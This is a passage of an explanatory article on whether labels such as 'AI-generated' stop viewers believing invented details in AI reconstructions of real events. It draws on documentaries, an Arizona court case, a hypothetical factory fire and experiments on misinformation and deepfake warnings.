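# Do disclosure labels stop viewers believing the invented details of AI reconstructions?

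## What is a synthetic reconstruction, and what would it mean for its label to work?

A synthetic reconstruction is an AI-generated image, sound recording or video that stages a real event and mixes documented facts with invented details. An invented detail is a specific element for which no record exists, such as a sentence someone speaks, an object in a room or a gesture. Documentary-makers have long filled gaps in the record with actors and sets, and viewers could usually tell that they were watching actors, but AI has made reconstructions harder to recognise. *Be Brave*, a documentary about the founder of the Diesel fashion brand, premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026 with AI-generated video among its interviews and archive footage. According to Reuters' *AI-powered documentary tests cinema’s boundaries in Venice* (2026), the video is so convincing that viewers will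 probably struggle to realise that many sequences are not real.

Viewers who cannot tell from the picture what is real depend on a disclosure label, meaning any notice that material is AI-generated, altered, dramatised or fictional. Film-makers use labels by choice, and some laws and platforms require them. A label can "work" in several senses.

### Two uses in documentaries

Ava DuVernay's *14th* (2026) is about the US constitutional amendment that established birthright citizenship. Her team used AI to animate archive photographs. According to The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest*, most of the animated pictures show Black social clubs and school groups, and the figures repeat certain movements in a loop. A reviewer quoted in Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026) saw the subjects "blink, laugh, and fidget". Other stills gain only an illusion of depth, which The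 A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* compares to a stereoscope.

In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI*, DuVernay says her team animated public-domain photographs and did not fabricate a person or imitate anyone's voice saying things they never said. She adds that audiences have told her the result brings them closer to the period. Her distinction is fair, and the inventions in *14th* are small, but they are still inventions. A photograph documents that a woman sat in front of a camera, but nothing documents that she then laughed. Few viewers will form a false belief about constitutional history from a laugh, but they may form one about what footage exists in the archive. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary professionals, warned in its 2024 guidelines that turning a photograph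 into a moving image can imply that a film camera was present when none was. As of 28 October 2026, Token Runner could not confirm whether *14th* labels its animated shots, and found no mention of a label in the reviews, trailer and press notes it consulted.

The British broadcaster ITV went further in a documentary about the 2006 plot to smuggle liquid explosives onto transatlantic airliners, using AI to recreate the people involved and key events. Creamer (2026) reports in *ITV Exposure doc to use AI for drama recon* that performers consented to the use of their images, and an AI artist then built the characters by using prompts to change the performers' faces and physiques. The team also generated places too dangerous or remote to film, such as the part of north-western Pakistan where al-Qaeda ran training camps. The senior producer, Tim Maynard, called the style "stylised, impressionistic"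 and distinct from both archive footage and conventional drama. A distinctive style may itself alert viewers, but only those who recognise what it signifies. Creamer mentions an end-title credit for the performers but no on-screen label for the scenes. TV Guide's listing, *Terror in the Skies*, billed the programme as "a look at the thwarted 2006 terrorist attack".

### A made-up example: the factory fire

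A made-up case is more useful than either of these films for seeing what a label has to do, because both films make it hard to separate fact from invention element by element. In this example, a one-minute AI video shows a fire at a furniture factory. Newspapers and an inspector's report document that the fire happened on 9 March 1974 in a town called Eastmere and injured eleven people. The video gets these three facts right, but it also invents three details: a foreman shouts, "Nobody leaves until the order is done," a crate props open a fire door, and a worker runs back inside after reaching the yard.

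Some of these inventions matter more than others. The foreman's sentence puts blame on the company, and the propped-open door would explain why the fire spread. A viewer could come away convinced, without any evidence, that the managers were negligent. The worker running back explains nothing about the cause, though it may well be the image people remember.

The documented facts in a reconstruction make its invented details harder to catch. A video about a wholly invented event falls outside the definition because it stages nothing real, and it is easier to check. 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views* describes a YouTube video about a murder that supposedly took place in Littleton, Colorado. Almost two million people watched it, and some sensibly asked why *The Denver Post* had never covered the murder. Looking into that question would lead them to the answer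 that there was no murder. A viewer who ran the same check on the Eastmere video would find the fire, the date and the eleven injured, and so would probably trust the rest of the video more.

### What a label has to achieve

Suppose the makers put the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the fire video. For those words to protect a viewer from the propped-open door, she has to do four things:

1. Notice the label.
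2. Accept that the video is synthetic.
3. Discount the invented details when she judges what happened and who was at fault.
4. Go on discounting them weeks later, when she may remember the door and have forgotten the label.

Researchers need a different question for each step. To test noticing, they can ask viewers whether the video carried a label and what the label's words were. To test acceptance, they can ask whether the scene was filmed or generated. To test discounting, they should ask about the event itself, such as whether the fire door was open and how responsible the company was. To test persistence, they should ask those same questions about the event after a delay.

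A label can succeed at one step and fail at the next. A viewer may read the label and disbelieve it, or take it to mean that someone used AI to sharpen old footage. The gap between accepting the label and discounting the invented details is even wider, partly because an accurate re-enactment is as synthetic as an inaccurate one. Someone who accepts that a computer generated every frame of the fire video has learned nothing about whether the door was open, and she may reasonably assume that the makers did their research. A survey in which nine out of ten viewers correctly identify a video as AI-generated therefore provides evidence about acceptance but does not test discounting. Discounting also has to be selective, since a viewer who rejects the whole video rejects three true facts along with the three inventions.

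An Arizona court case suggests that a viewer can know a video is AI-generated and still believe what it invents. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident, and a jury later found him guilty of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played an AI video in which her brother's likeness forgave his killer in words she had written. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* quotes the figure introducing itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", so the judge could hardly have mistaken the video for a real recording. Yet Gault (2026), *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports from the court documents that he said he loved the video, felt it "was genuine", and referred to the victim's "obvious forgiveness". There is no record of Pelkey forgiving his killer. The forgiveness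 was his sister's account of what he would have felt, but the judge seems to have attributed it to Pelkey himself.

The Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing because the video was not reliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The court also wrote that the video "does not reflect actual events", which makes it a borderline case under the definition used here, since it shows a real person giving a speech he never gave about a real killing. The case is at most suggestive evidence that disclosure fails. The judge imposed the maximum term of ten and a half years after watching a plea full of forgiveness, so it is unclear whether the video affected the sentence, or in which direction. Wales told Gault that the judge spoke for around half an hour and mentioned the video once.

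### General warnings, item-level labels and detail-level labels

The notice in the Arizona video covered how its makers produced it but not who wrote the words. Labels vary widely in how specific they are, and it helps to distinguish three levels. A general warning tells viewers that fakes or errors exist, but not that this item contains one. An item-level label identifies a particular video or image as synthetic or fake. A detail-level label names the invented element and, where possible, adds what is known instead.

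| Level | Possible wording for the fire video | What the viewer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Some history videos on this site contain AI-generated scenes." | Whether this is one of them, and which parts are invented |
| Item-level label | "This video is AI-generated." | Which parts are invented |
| Detail-level label | "There is no record of what the foreman said, of a propped-open door or of anyone running back inside." | Nothing about these three details, as long as she remembers the notice |

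Labels also differ in content. A process label describes how the material was made ("AI-generated"), while a harm label warns that the material may mislead or is false. The Arizona disclosure was an item-level process label. A detail-level version would have read, "Stacey Wales wrote these words."

Film-makers who disclose mostly do so at the item level, though the items differ in size. Starling Lab (2026) notes that *Railbound*, which animates still photographs of people living as hobos on trains, is explicit about its mixed character from the opening credits onward. In *Declarations*, their statement on a PBS film about Black Americans in the Revolutionary War, Holman and Tepler (2026) explain that a rough black frame sets off the AI-assisted visuals from everything else. *Ghost in the Machine* displays either "AI" or "NOT AI" in the top right-hand corner of the screen throughout, a feature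 that an interviewer for the magazine Documentary called brilliant. Labelling each shot is much more informative than one notice at the start, but it is still labelling at the item level. With "AI" in the corner of the fire video, a viewer would know that the shot of the door is synthetic but could not tell that the door is invented while the date on the factory calendar is documented.

The cues that professionals suggest can also mark a scene without showing which of its details are invented. Rachel Antell, a co-founder of the Archival Producers Alliance, describes a "contract" under which audiences may assume that what a documentary shows them is true. In NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the ‘Wild West’ of Generative AI in Documentaries*, she asks for more transparency when an element belongs to a specific time, place or person, and suggests an on-screen note, a watermark or an explicit mention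 in the film. A shift into sepia can also serve as a cue. Of these, only a note or a spoken explanation could separate the inventions from the facts, and only if the film-maker chose to spell them out.

A few existing designs come closer to labelling individual details. Netflix's *The Investigation of Lucy Letby* labels two disguised interviewees "digitally anonymized", according to PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* (2026). The label doesn't mention AI, but it gives viewers an idea of what the film-makers changed and why. Google's animated version of the Harley-Davidson Museum's archive, which Token Runner describes, lets viewers switch between the AI video and the original photograph, so they can see exactly what the record contains.

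Published experiments can be hard to compare because researchers use "specific warning" for labels at two of these levels. In work on deepfakes, it generally means a notice that the video is fake, which is an item-level label. In work on errors in history films, it can mean a notice that identifies an upcoming error, which is a detail-level label. For the fire video, the first would read "this video is fake" and the second "the propped-open door is invented". Two papers could therefore report opposite results for specific warnings without contradicting each other, because they tested different kinds of label.

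### Measuring what remains

Even with the labels sorted out, a researcher needs a measure of how much influence survives them. Residual influence, R, is the share of the unlabelled material's effect that remains when the material carries a label:

R = (L − C) / (U − C)

Here L is mean belief in the invented detail among people who saw the labelled version, U is the mean among people who saw the unlabelled version, and C is the mean among people who saw neither. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to these three groups and asks everyone how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the fire door at Eastmere was propped open. In this made-up example, C is 20, because a propped-open door is a plausible guess even for people who saw no video, U is 70 and L is 45. The unlabelled video raised belief by 50 points and the labelled one by 25, so R = 25/50 = 0.5, which means that half of the video's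 effect remained despite the label.

An R of 0 would mean that the label removed the whole effect, and an R of 1 would mean that it removed none of it. A negative R would mean that labelled viewers believed in the door less than people who had never seen the video. An R above 1 would mean that the label increased the effect.

Researchers cannot calculate R without a no-exposure group. With only the 70 and the 45, they could correctly report that the label lowered belief by 25 points. But if people who never saw the video would also have averaged 45, the label removed the video's entire effect and R is 0. If they would have averaged 0, the label left most of the effect in place and R is 45/70, or about 0.64.

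R is unreliable when the unlabelled video barely changes belief, because U − C is then close to zero and small errors in the averages can change R greatly. Each value of R also applies to only one detail at one time. The foreman's sentence may have a different R from the door, and R can rise over several weeks even as belief among labelled viewers falls, because people forget unlabelled videos too.

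R also doesn't show where a label failed. An average of 45 could arise because every viewer noticed the label and lowered their belief in the door halfway from 70 to 20, or because half of them missed the label and stayed at 70 while the other half dropped to 20. A larger label might help in the second situation but would do little in the first, so a good study asks viewers whether they noticed and accepted the label, as well as what they believe.

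The Arizona case provides one observation of the L kind and no comparison for it. Nobody knows what sentence the judge would have given if Wales had read her script aloud instead. If the ruling stands, she intends to say the same things in person at the resentencing, but Gault reports that she will be addressing the same judge, who has already seen the video.

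## Why would anyone believe a detail they were told is invented?

A viewer can accept the label on the Eastmere video and still believe that someone had propped the fire door open. Psychologists have at least five explanations for this. The propped door may explain something that would otherwise puzzle her. She may remember it but forget where she saw it. She may have believed it as soon as she understood it, before she could apply the label. It may feel true because it is familiar, or she may have been too absorbed in the story to question it. Several of these could apply to the same viewer, but which label would work best depends on the explanation.

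### Details that explain what happened

Continued influence is the effect that information keeps having on people's reasoning after someone tells them it is false. The best-known experiments on it concern a fire. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), a forerunner of their much-cited 1994 article, Johnson and Seifert gave 61 students thirteen short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. An early message blamed a short circuit in a closet, and the next reported that the closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Some students then read a correction saying that the closet had been empty, while others received no correction. A comparison group read from the start that the closet was empty, and their messages mentioned paint and gas cylinders only as goods sold by a shop across the street.

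The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and a coder counted the answers that relied on paint, gas or careless storage. Uncorrected students gave an average of 3.88 such answers, corrected students 3.40 and the comparison group 1.13. With the comparison group as a rough baseline, residual influence (R) is 2.27/2.75, or about 0.83. Forgetting cannot fully explain this influence, because 80% of the corrected students recalled the correction.

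Hearing about paint and gas was not enough to produce the effect, since most students in the comparison group remembered what the shop sold but rarely used it to explain the fire. How the researchers asked also made a large difference. When they asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of all the students named the paint and gas. A study of the Eastmere video that asked only "Was the fire door propped open?" might therefore miss influence that would appear in answers to "Why did the fire spread so fast?"

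*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes two main accounts of continued influence. In the model-updating account, people who follow an event build a mental model of its causes and effects. Without the paint and gas, the explosions have no cause, so people keep using the false detail rather than leave a gap. In the selective-retrieval account, people have both the false detail and its correction in memory, but a question about the explosions brings only the false detail to mind.

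A second experiment by Johnson and Seifert, with 81 students, favours the idea of a gap. Students who read only that the closet was empty drew an average of 4.14 inferences about paint, gas or carelessness, hardly fewer than the 4.32 of uncorrected students. Those who also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums drew 2.60, close to the 2.10 of students who had read about the rags and never about the paint. The replacement cause clearly reduced the inferences more than the correction alone did, even though only 75% of students given both recalled the correction, against 95% of those given just the correction. This doesn't rule out the selective-retrieval account, since a person may recall a correction when asked about it and still not think of it while explaining an explosion.

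Students given the new cause still mentioned the paint and gas directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 3.47 for uncorrected students and 0.29 for those who had never read that the materials were in the closet.

A label on a reconstruction should work better if it replaces the invented detail with what actually happened. "There is no record of a propped-open door" only denies the detail. If the inspector had found that the fire spread through a lift shaft, the label could include that finding. But film-makers often invent a detail because nobody knows what happened, so there is nothing to replace it with.

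People may also wonder why anyone mentioned the paint if it was never there. If so, explaining why the false report was made should help. Connor Desai and Reimers tested this with 365 American adults, who read the warehouse story as a series of social media posts. Some corrections attributed the false report to a lie or an honest error, while others said only that it was false. They found no evidence that the explanations helped, in this experiment or a follow-up. A note that the makers invented the door "for dramatic effect" would probably add little, because it doesn't explain how the fire spread. The follow-up also included a new story, about a van crash, in which continued influence was much weaker, so the warehouse results are a poor guide to how large the effect usually is.

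### Losing track of the source

Source monitoring is how people decide where a remembered detail came from. The psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues argued in 1993 that people often infer a memory's origin from its qualities, such as how vivid or familiar it is. A month later, a viewer who clearly pictures the propped-open door may conclude that she saw it in a news report.

Nash, Wade and Brewer (2009), in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, used video to find out which qualities of doctored images mislead people. Sixty volunteers each watched a research assistant perform 26 simple actions and copied them. Two days later they watched twelve clips, two of which showed actions they had never performed, such as saluting or clicking their fingers. For those two actions, one group saw doctored footage in which they appeared to be watching the assistant. Another saw the same footage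 with their half of the screen masked, and a third saw a stranger perform the actions in a different room. Everyone then rated how strongly they believed they had performed each action and how clearly they remembered doing so.

Even the clips of a stranger made people more inclined to think they had performed the actions. Nash and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. After people watch a salute, the idea of saluting comes to mind easily, and they mistake that ease for memory. The footage that included the volunteers had a far larger effect, which the researchers attribute mainly to its credibility. When people see apparent proof that they did something, they accept a fainter feeling as a memory. Showing the right room and the right assistant had no detectable further effect, so richer imagery seems to have mattered little.

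A label can make a video less credible, but the viewer has still seen the door. This suggests that labels should remove a large part of the effect, but not all of it. The comparison with Eastmere is imperfect because these volunteers were judging their own past actions, while most viewers of a historical reconstruction were never at the event.

People do not always forget where a detail came from. In experiments described in *Editing misleading information from memory*, participants read a misleading account of an event and later received a clear warning that some of the information was wrong. They could discard the errors and recover the original facts even when the warning came 45 minutes after they had read the account. The Eastmere viewer, however, has no earlier memory of the real door to recover.

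### Belief on first understanding

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it. Rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort, and a distracted person may not take it. If he is right, a label in the corner of the screen works only for viewers who have attention to spare.

Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, describe a 1993 experiment in which Gilbert and his colleagues asked volunteers to act as trial judges and read two crime reports in which red type marked the false statements. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other milder. Half of the volunteers also searched for digits on the screen while they read these statements. The distracted readers misremembered more false statements as true, and those statements influenced their judgments of the criminals more.

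Pantazi and colleagues adapted the experiment to find out what happens without distraction. In their first version, 74 students in Brussels listened to crime reports read by a man and a woman, and knew which one was reading the false statements. To distract them, half also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. Students gave harsher judgments when the false statements made a crime sound worse than when they made it sound milder. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations among distracted students and 0.57 among the others. The effect appeared again, with and without distraction, in an on-screen version that showed true statements in green and false ones in red.

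These results cast doubt on disclosure labels. In the warehouse experiments, students were first told about the paint and gas as fact and were corrected later. In Brussels, each false statement came with a notice identifying exactly what was false, much as a detail-level label would. Attentive students still relied on the statements. It is unclear how much the notices helped, because no group received the false statements without them.

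The same results count against Gilbert's explanation. If people believe statements automatically and need effort to reject them, distraction should have made students more easily misled, but it did not. Pantazi and colleagues think the error more likely arises later, when people remember a statement but forget it was tagged "false", or could recall the tag but disregard it. Their case is good but not conclusive. In the on-screen version, distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the trials in the distracting task, so they may have largely ignored it, although their memory for the reports did suffer.

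Other researchers object that people can reject a statement quickly and without trying when it contradicts what they know. For example, reading a false statement makes it harder to give a positive response in an unrelated task. This ability helps against claims such as "the Earth is flat", but it offers little protection in the Eastmere case, because hardly any viewer knows anything about the door.

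The Brussels team also presented the statements one at a time, each with the word "true" or "false" beneath it. The overall tendency to remember false statements as true disappeared, although a smaller effect remained for some statements. People may find it easier to remember the label on an isolated claim than on one sentence in a continuous story, such as a reconstruction.

### Familiarity

Repetition makes claims feel true. In a typical experiment, people read a set of statements, later judge a mixture of old and new ones, and tend to judge the old ones as truer. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* (Nash, 2018) reviews earlier studies that found the effect even when people knew that the source was unreliable,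 or knew at first that the claim was false.

Nash tested whether a picture could influence people despite its low credibility. He showed 203 British adults a photograph of the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. Some saw the genuine picture. Others saw a doctored one showing protest placards, riot police and a worried runner, with or without a prominent notice that the image had been "Photoshopped". Everyone then estimated how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest.

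The average estimates were 33 for the genuine photograph, 68 for the doctored one and 59 for the doctored one with the notice. With the genuine photograph as the baseline, R is about 0.75. But the medians were 5, 35 and 10, which give an R of only about 0.17. A few very high estimates pull the averages up, so the notice may have helped the typical viewer far more than the averages indicate. The difference between the doctored photograph with and without the notice was not statistically significant, so neither interpretation can be ruled out.

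Two further experiments used a photograph of the 2011 royal wedding and replaced the notice with deliberately clumsy editing, including a police motorcycle with no front wheel. Across all three experiments, convincing fakes raised estimates of the number of protesters by 0.70 standard deviations, and obvious or labelled fakes by 0.50.

People answered moments after seeing the pictures, so they had little time to forget that they were fake. Nash suggests that the images made the idea of unrest familiar, or reminded people of protests they had seen elsewhere. A simpler possibility is that "Photoshopped" was too vague. In a small pilot study, 27 of 32 people could repeat the gist of the notice, but a reader could reasonably have assumed it meant that an editor had adjusted the colours. The label described how the whole picture was made, without identifying the invented details. A notice saying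 "an artist added the protesters" might have worked much better.

### Absorption in the story

Transportation is absorption in a story. A viewer anxiously following the worker back into the burning factory is probably not asking how the film-makers know he went. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who developed the idea in a 2000 article, found that readers who were more absorbed in a story agreed more with the beliefs it implied. That pattern alone doesn't show that absorption changed their minds, since people may get absorbed more easily in stories that fit what they already think.

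If absorption is the problem, people should pick up fewer errors from separate statements than from a story. The Brussels experiments fit this prediction, but Pantazi and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Fazio, Dolan and Marsh in which people picked up more false information from a list than from a coherent story. The warnings may explain the difference. The Brussels students knew which statements were false, whereas the readers in the 2014 study had only a vague warning that errors existed. A list may help people remember each item, which is useful if they also remember that the item is false, but harmful if nobody told them. So a detail-level label might work better with separate statements and a general warning with a coherent story, in which case absorption would explain only part of the result.

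### The case that memory keeps fact and fiction apart

All of this can make people sound more gullible than they are. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, point out that people spend much of their lives with novels, films and games and generally remember which parts of their knowledge are fictional. Anyone who regularly confused fiction with fact would struggle to plan or make decisions.

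They propose that memory keeps fiction separate from fact in three ways. People can reason from content, since a memory of a flying broomstick can't be of a real event. They can trace a memory to its source, such as a Harry Potter novel, and recall that the source is fiction. Or they can rely on a direct mental link between the remembered thing and the concept of fiction, formed when they first learned about it. For example, adults know that Santa Claus is fictional, even though a man who looked like him could exist and few remember who told them the truth.

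Gander and colleagues' theory still needs testing, but it is useful here because it predicts when people will come to believe fictional details. Reasoning from content fails when the content is realistic. Tracing the source fails when the source mixes fact and fiction, because knowing that a scene came from the Eastmere video does not settle whether the scene happened. Almost any synthetic reconstruction is realistic and mixes fact with fiction, so viewers have to rely on the direct link, which can attach to one element of a story and not another. The theory assumes that people store information as fact unless something indicates otherwise, and that inattention can leave the link weak or missing. The words "AI-generated" give a viewer no reason to attach the link to the door rather than to the date of the fire.

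The reassuring part of the theory also may not fully apply to reconstructions. Gander and colleagues define fiction as information that the audience is not meant to check against the real world, and they exclude lies and fake news. They also say that audiences generally take documentaries as factual. The Eastmere video concerns a real fire and invites viewers to learn about it. People's ability to remember that Hogwarts does not exist may therefore be a poor guide to how they will remember a fire door in Eastmere.

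### Are moving pictures worse than text?

Direct comparisons give little support to the idea that realistic video misleads people more than words do, though much of the worry about synthetic reconstructions is based on it. Murphy and Flynn (2022), in *Deepfake false memories*, showed 682 people fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video, meaning realistic footage of someone saying or doing something they never did. Some people reported remembering the invented events, but the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than the other formats.

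*Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) tested whether deepfakes could make people remember film remakes that do not exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. The average false memory rate among the 436 participants was 49%, but simple text descriptions distorted memory as effectively as the deepfakes. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) likewise found that fabricated video was no more deceptive than fabricated text or audio.

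The experiment with doctored footage of people watching a research assistant seems to suggest the opposite, but it compared different kinds of video and had no text condition. Its most powerful clips also appeared to prove something about the viewer's own past, which a reconstruction of a historical event can rarely do.

Video may do more damage overall, even if each detail is no more persuasive than it would be in print. A writer who doesn't know whether the fire door was open can leave it out, but a film-maker who stages a shot of the corridor has to show the door in some position, and also has to choose the workers' expressions and what lies on the floor. A video may therefore contain far more inventions than any label could list. The three comparisons don't address this, because they measured how well a given falsehood works in different formats, not how many falsehoods each format requires.

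### Where the explanations make different predictions

| Explanation | When a label should fail most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the mental model | The invented detail explains something important | Saying what happened instead |
| Failure to retrieve the correction | The detail comes to mind more easily than the label | A reminder when the viewer makes a judgment |
| Loss of the source | Much time has passed, or the scene resembles archive footage | A visual style that viewers remember along with the scene |
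| Belief on first understanding | The viewer is distracted or the scene moves quickly | Time to stop and think |
| Familiarity | The viewer has met the detail many times | Fewer repetitions |
| Transportation | The story is gripping | Interrupting it |

The most practical disagreement is over whether labels should name the invented detail. A label saying that nobody knows whether the fire door was propped open has to mention the propped-open door again. If familiarity is the main problem, this repetition could strengthen the belief the label is meant to correct, especially once viewers forget the rest of the sentence. If the main problem is that viewers can't tell which details to discount, naming the door should help. A researcher could compare an "AI-generated" label with a notice about the door, measuring belief in the detail immediately and again some weeks later.

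Comparing the door with the worker who runs back inside would provide another test, because only the door would explain why the fire spread. If people hold on to inventions to complete their model of an event, R should be higher for the door. If they forget where vivid memories came from, R could well be higher for the worker, and should rise with time. The gap in the model, by contrast, is there from the start, and the warehouse students relied on the paint and gas within a single session.

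Distracting some viewers while they watch, preferably with a task they cannot ignore, would test Gilbert's account again. He would expect R to be higher among them than among viewers who gave the video and its label their full attention. If people instead struggle to work out consciously where the door came from, distracting them while they answer the questions should matter more than distracting them while they watch.

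## Do people who are told a video is fake still rely on what it shows?

In three experiments, about half of the people who had read that a video was a deepfake still used it to decide whether someone was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky ran these experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), because earlier studies of deepfake warnings could not measure residual influence (R), the influence a video still has after a warning. Some of those studies asked only whether viewers found a video credible or would share it, and most used satirical clips that participants might already have seen. None had a comparison group that never received the video's message, which is needed to calculate R.

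### A confession in a bar

Clark and Lewandowsky made a video in which John Carter, a fictional local government official, sits in a bar with a glass of wine while someone across the table seems to be filming him in secret. Carter admits taking a bribe, says he is fairly sure nobody can prove it, and mentions that the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. The full script appears in the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*. An actor performed the scene, and the researchers used face-swapping software to give him another man's face. For the control version, they kept the actor's face and drowned out the incriminating words with the noise of a slot machine.

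Before watching the deepfake, some participants read an item-level label saying that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both notices then explained that deepfakes appear to show people doing or saying things they never did or said. The item-level label was therefore much more informative than the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a screen. Anyone who read it to the end had good reason to think that Carter never spoke the words in the video.

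Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, "impossible to say", was the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. They also rated whether the video was a deepfake and explained both answers in their own words.

The first experiment compared 75 Americans who saw the labelled deepfake with 100 who saw the control version. The average guilt rating was 0.87 in the labelled group and −0.40 in the control group, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. In their written explanations, 53% of the people who had read the label judged Carter guilty and cited what he said or did in the video, compared with 12% of the control group. Only ten of the 75 gave the label as their sole reason for thinking him innocent or declining to judge. The labelled video also made people think Carter less suitable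 for public office.

This experiment had no group that saw the deepfake without a label, so it could not show whether the label helped. The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added that group and another that received the general warning.

| What participants saw | People | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video | Average rating of whether it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
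| Control version | 48 | −0.29 | 10.4% | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 86.5% | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 40 | 0.73 | 62.5% | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, item-level label | 34 | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.88 |

Both notices greatly reduced the effect, but neither removed it. R is (0.73 + 0.29)/(2.14 + 0.29), or about 0.42, for the general warning and 0.91/2.43, or about 0.37, for the item-level label.

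The percentages in the table give higher values, 0.68 for the general warning and 0.48 for the item-level label. The ratings change with any loss of confidence, even from "definitely yes" to "maybe yes", whereas the percentages change only when someone stops judging Carter guilty because of the video. The notices seem to have made many people less sure of his guilt without changing their minds.

These figures are all imprecise because the groups were small. The published test results imply a 95% confidence interval for the item-level R of very roughly 0.09 to 0.66, even if the effect of the unlabelled video is treated as exactly known. As a loose check, R in the first experiment would be about 0.5, assuming its participants would have reacted to an unlabelled deepfake as those in the second did.

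The control group also differs slightly from people who never saw the video, because they watched a man talk quietly in a bar while noise covered the important words. That may have looked suspicious, and a few of them did judge him guilty. If people who never saw the video would have given lower ratings, the true R is somewhat higher than 0.37.

More surprisingly, the general warning reduced belief in Carter's guilt without making people any more likely to think the video was fake. The item-level label persuaded far more people that it was fake, yet guilt ratings were almost the same as with the general warning. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that a general warning makes people vaguely uncertain about video in general, which causes its own problems when a video is real. Identifying the specific video as fake may still reduce belief in guilt further, since a study with groups of 40 and 34 could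 easily miss a moderate difference, and the percentages weakly suggest one.

### A vegan and a burger

The third experiment tested whether the result depended on the video being about a corrupt official or being made by face-swapping. The researchers recorded an actor for three minutes and used generative AI to create an entirely new video of her. In it, she appears as Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer who apologises to her followers because someone saw her eating a burger. The 223 British participants saw either this deepfake or a real recording of the same script, with or without an item-level label.

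Without a label, 87.5% of those who saw the deepfake believed she had been seen eating a burger and cited the video. With the label, 56% did. This time there was no control group, so R is unknown, but it is at most 56/87.5, or 0.64. That would be its value if nobody would have believed the story without seeing the video. Any belief among people who had not seen it would make R lower.

The results are similar to those for the bribery video, even though the two videos have little in common. This suggests that the label's failure to remove the effect does not depend on how serious the accusation is or on one method of making deepfakes.

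### Accepting the label and using the video anyway

Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had read a warning and thought the video was a deepfake, to find out whether the video's remaining influence came only from viewers who rejected the warning.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the label believed the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole group, and 54% of them relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the second, 47 people who had read either warning believed the video was fake, and 45% of them relied on it. Their average guilt rating of 0.43 gives an R of about 0.30. In the third, half of the 30 people who accepted the label still relied on the video.

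Some people did not believe the label, but that explains only part of the video's remaining influence. In the second experiment, six of the 34 people who read the item-level label did not conclude that the video was fake. If those six had been as convinced of Carter's guilt as people who saw no label, and the other 28 had discounted the video completely, R would have been about 0.18, half the observed value.

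Some of the rest may be reasonable. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the label is correct. The clip is no evidence against Carter if the label is correct, but she has heard him confess if it is wrong. She should therefore keep roughly 30% of the suspicion that an unlabelled video would have given her. R would be about 0.3 in a group of such viewers, even though none of them had made a mistake. This calculation treats the guilt scale as a measure of probability, which it is only loosely, but it shows why an R above zero doesn't necessarily mean that viewers reasoned badly.

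Restricting the analysis to people who accepted the label probably solved only part of this problem. The researchers combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" answers about whether the video was a deepfake, so this group apparently includes some people who answered only "maybe". The paper describes the group as people who knew that the video was fake, which is too strong for anyone who answered "maybe". A separate analysis of those who answered "definitely yes" would be more convincing, though it would include very few people.

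When participants who accepted the label explained why they thought the video was fake, only about four in ten mentioned the label in the first two experiments, and two in ten in the third. Far more (62%, 71% and 80% in the three experiments) pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. Many viewers seem to have checked the label against the picture before accepting it. These videos date from 2022 to 2024, and AI video has improved greatly since. If a current reconstruction has no visible flaws, fewer viewers may believe its label.

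The researchers excluded anyone who could not say where Carter had hidden the money. This could have exaggerated the video's influence, because people who read the label and stopped listening would have failed that question. In the second experiment, however, the groups that read the item-level label ended up only slightly smaller than the others, so this cannot have affected the results much.

### A fake witness to a hit-and-run

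A larger study suggests that more of a video's influence may remain after it is labelled than the bribery experiment implies. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), including Clark and Lewandowsky, report two experiments with 1,250 British adults in each. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run that left a woman with fractured ribs and a head injury. It included a statement by a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the dangerous road and said that the culprit would be caught.

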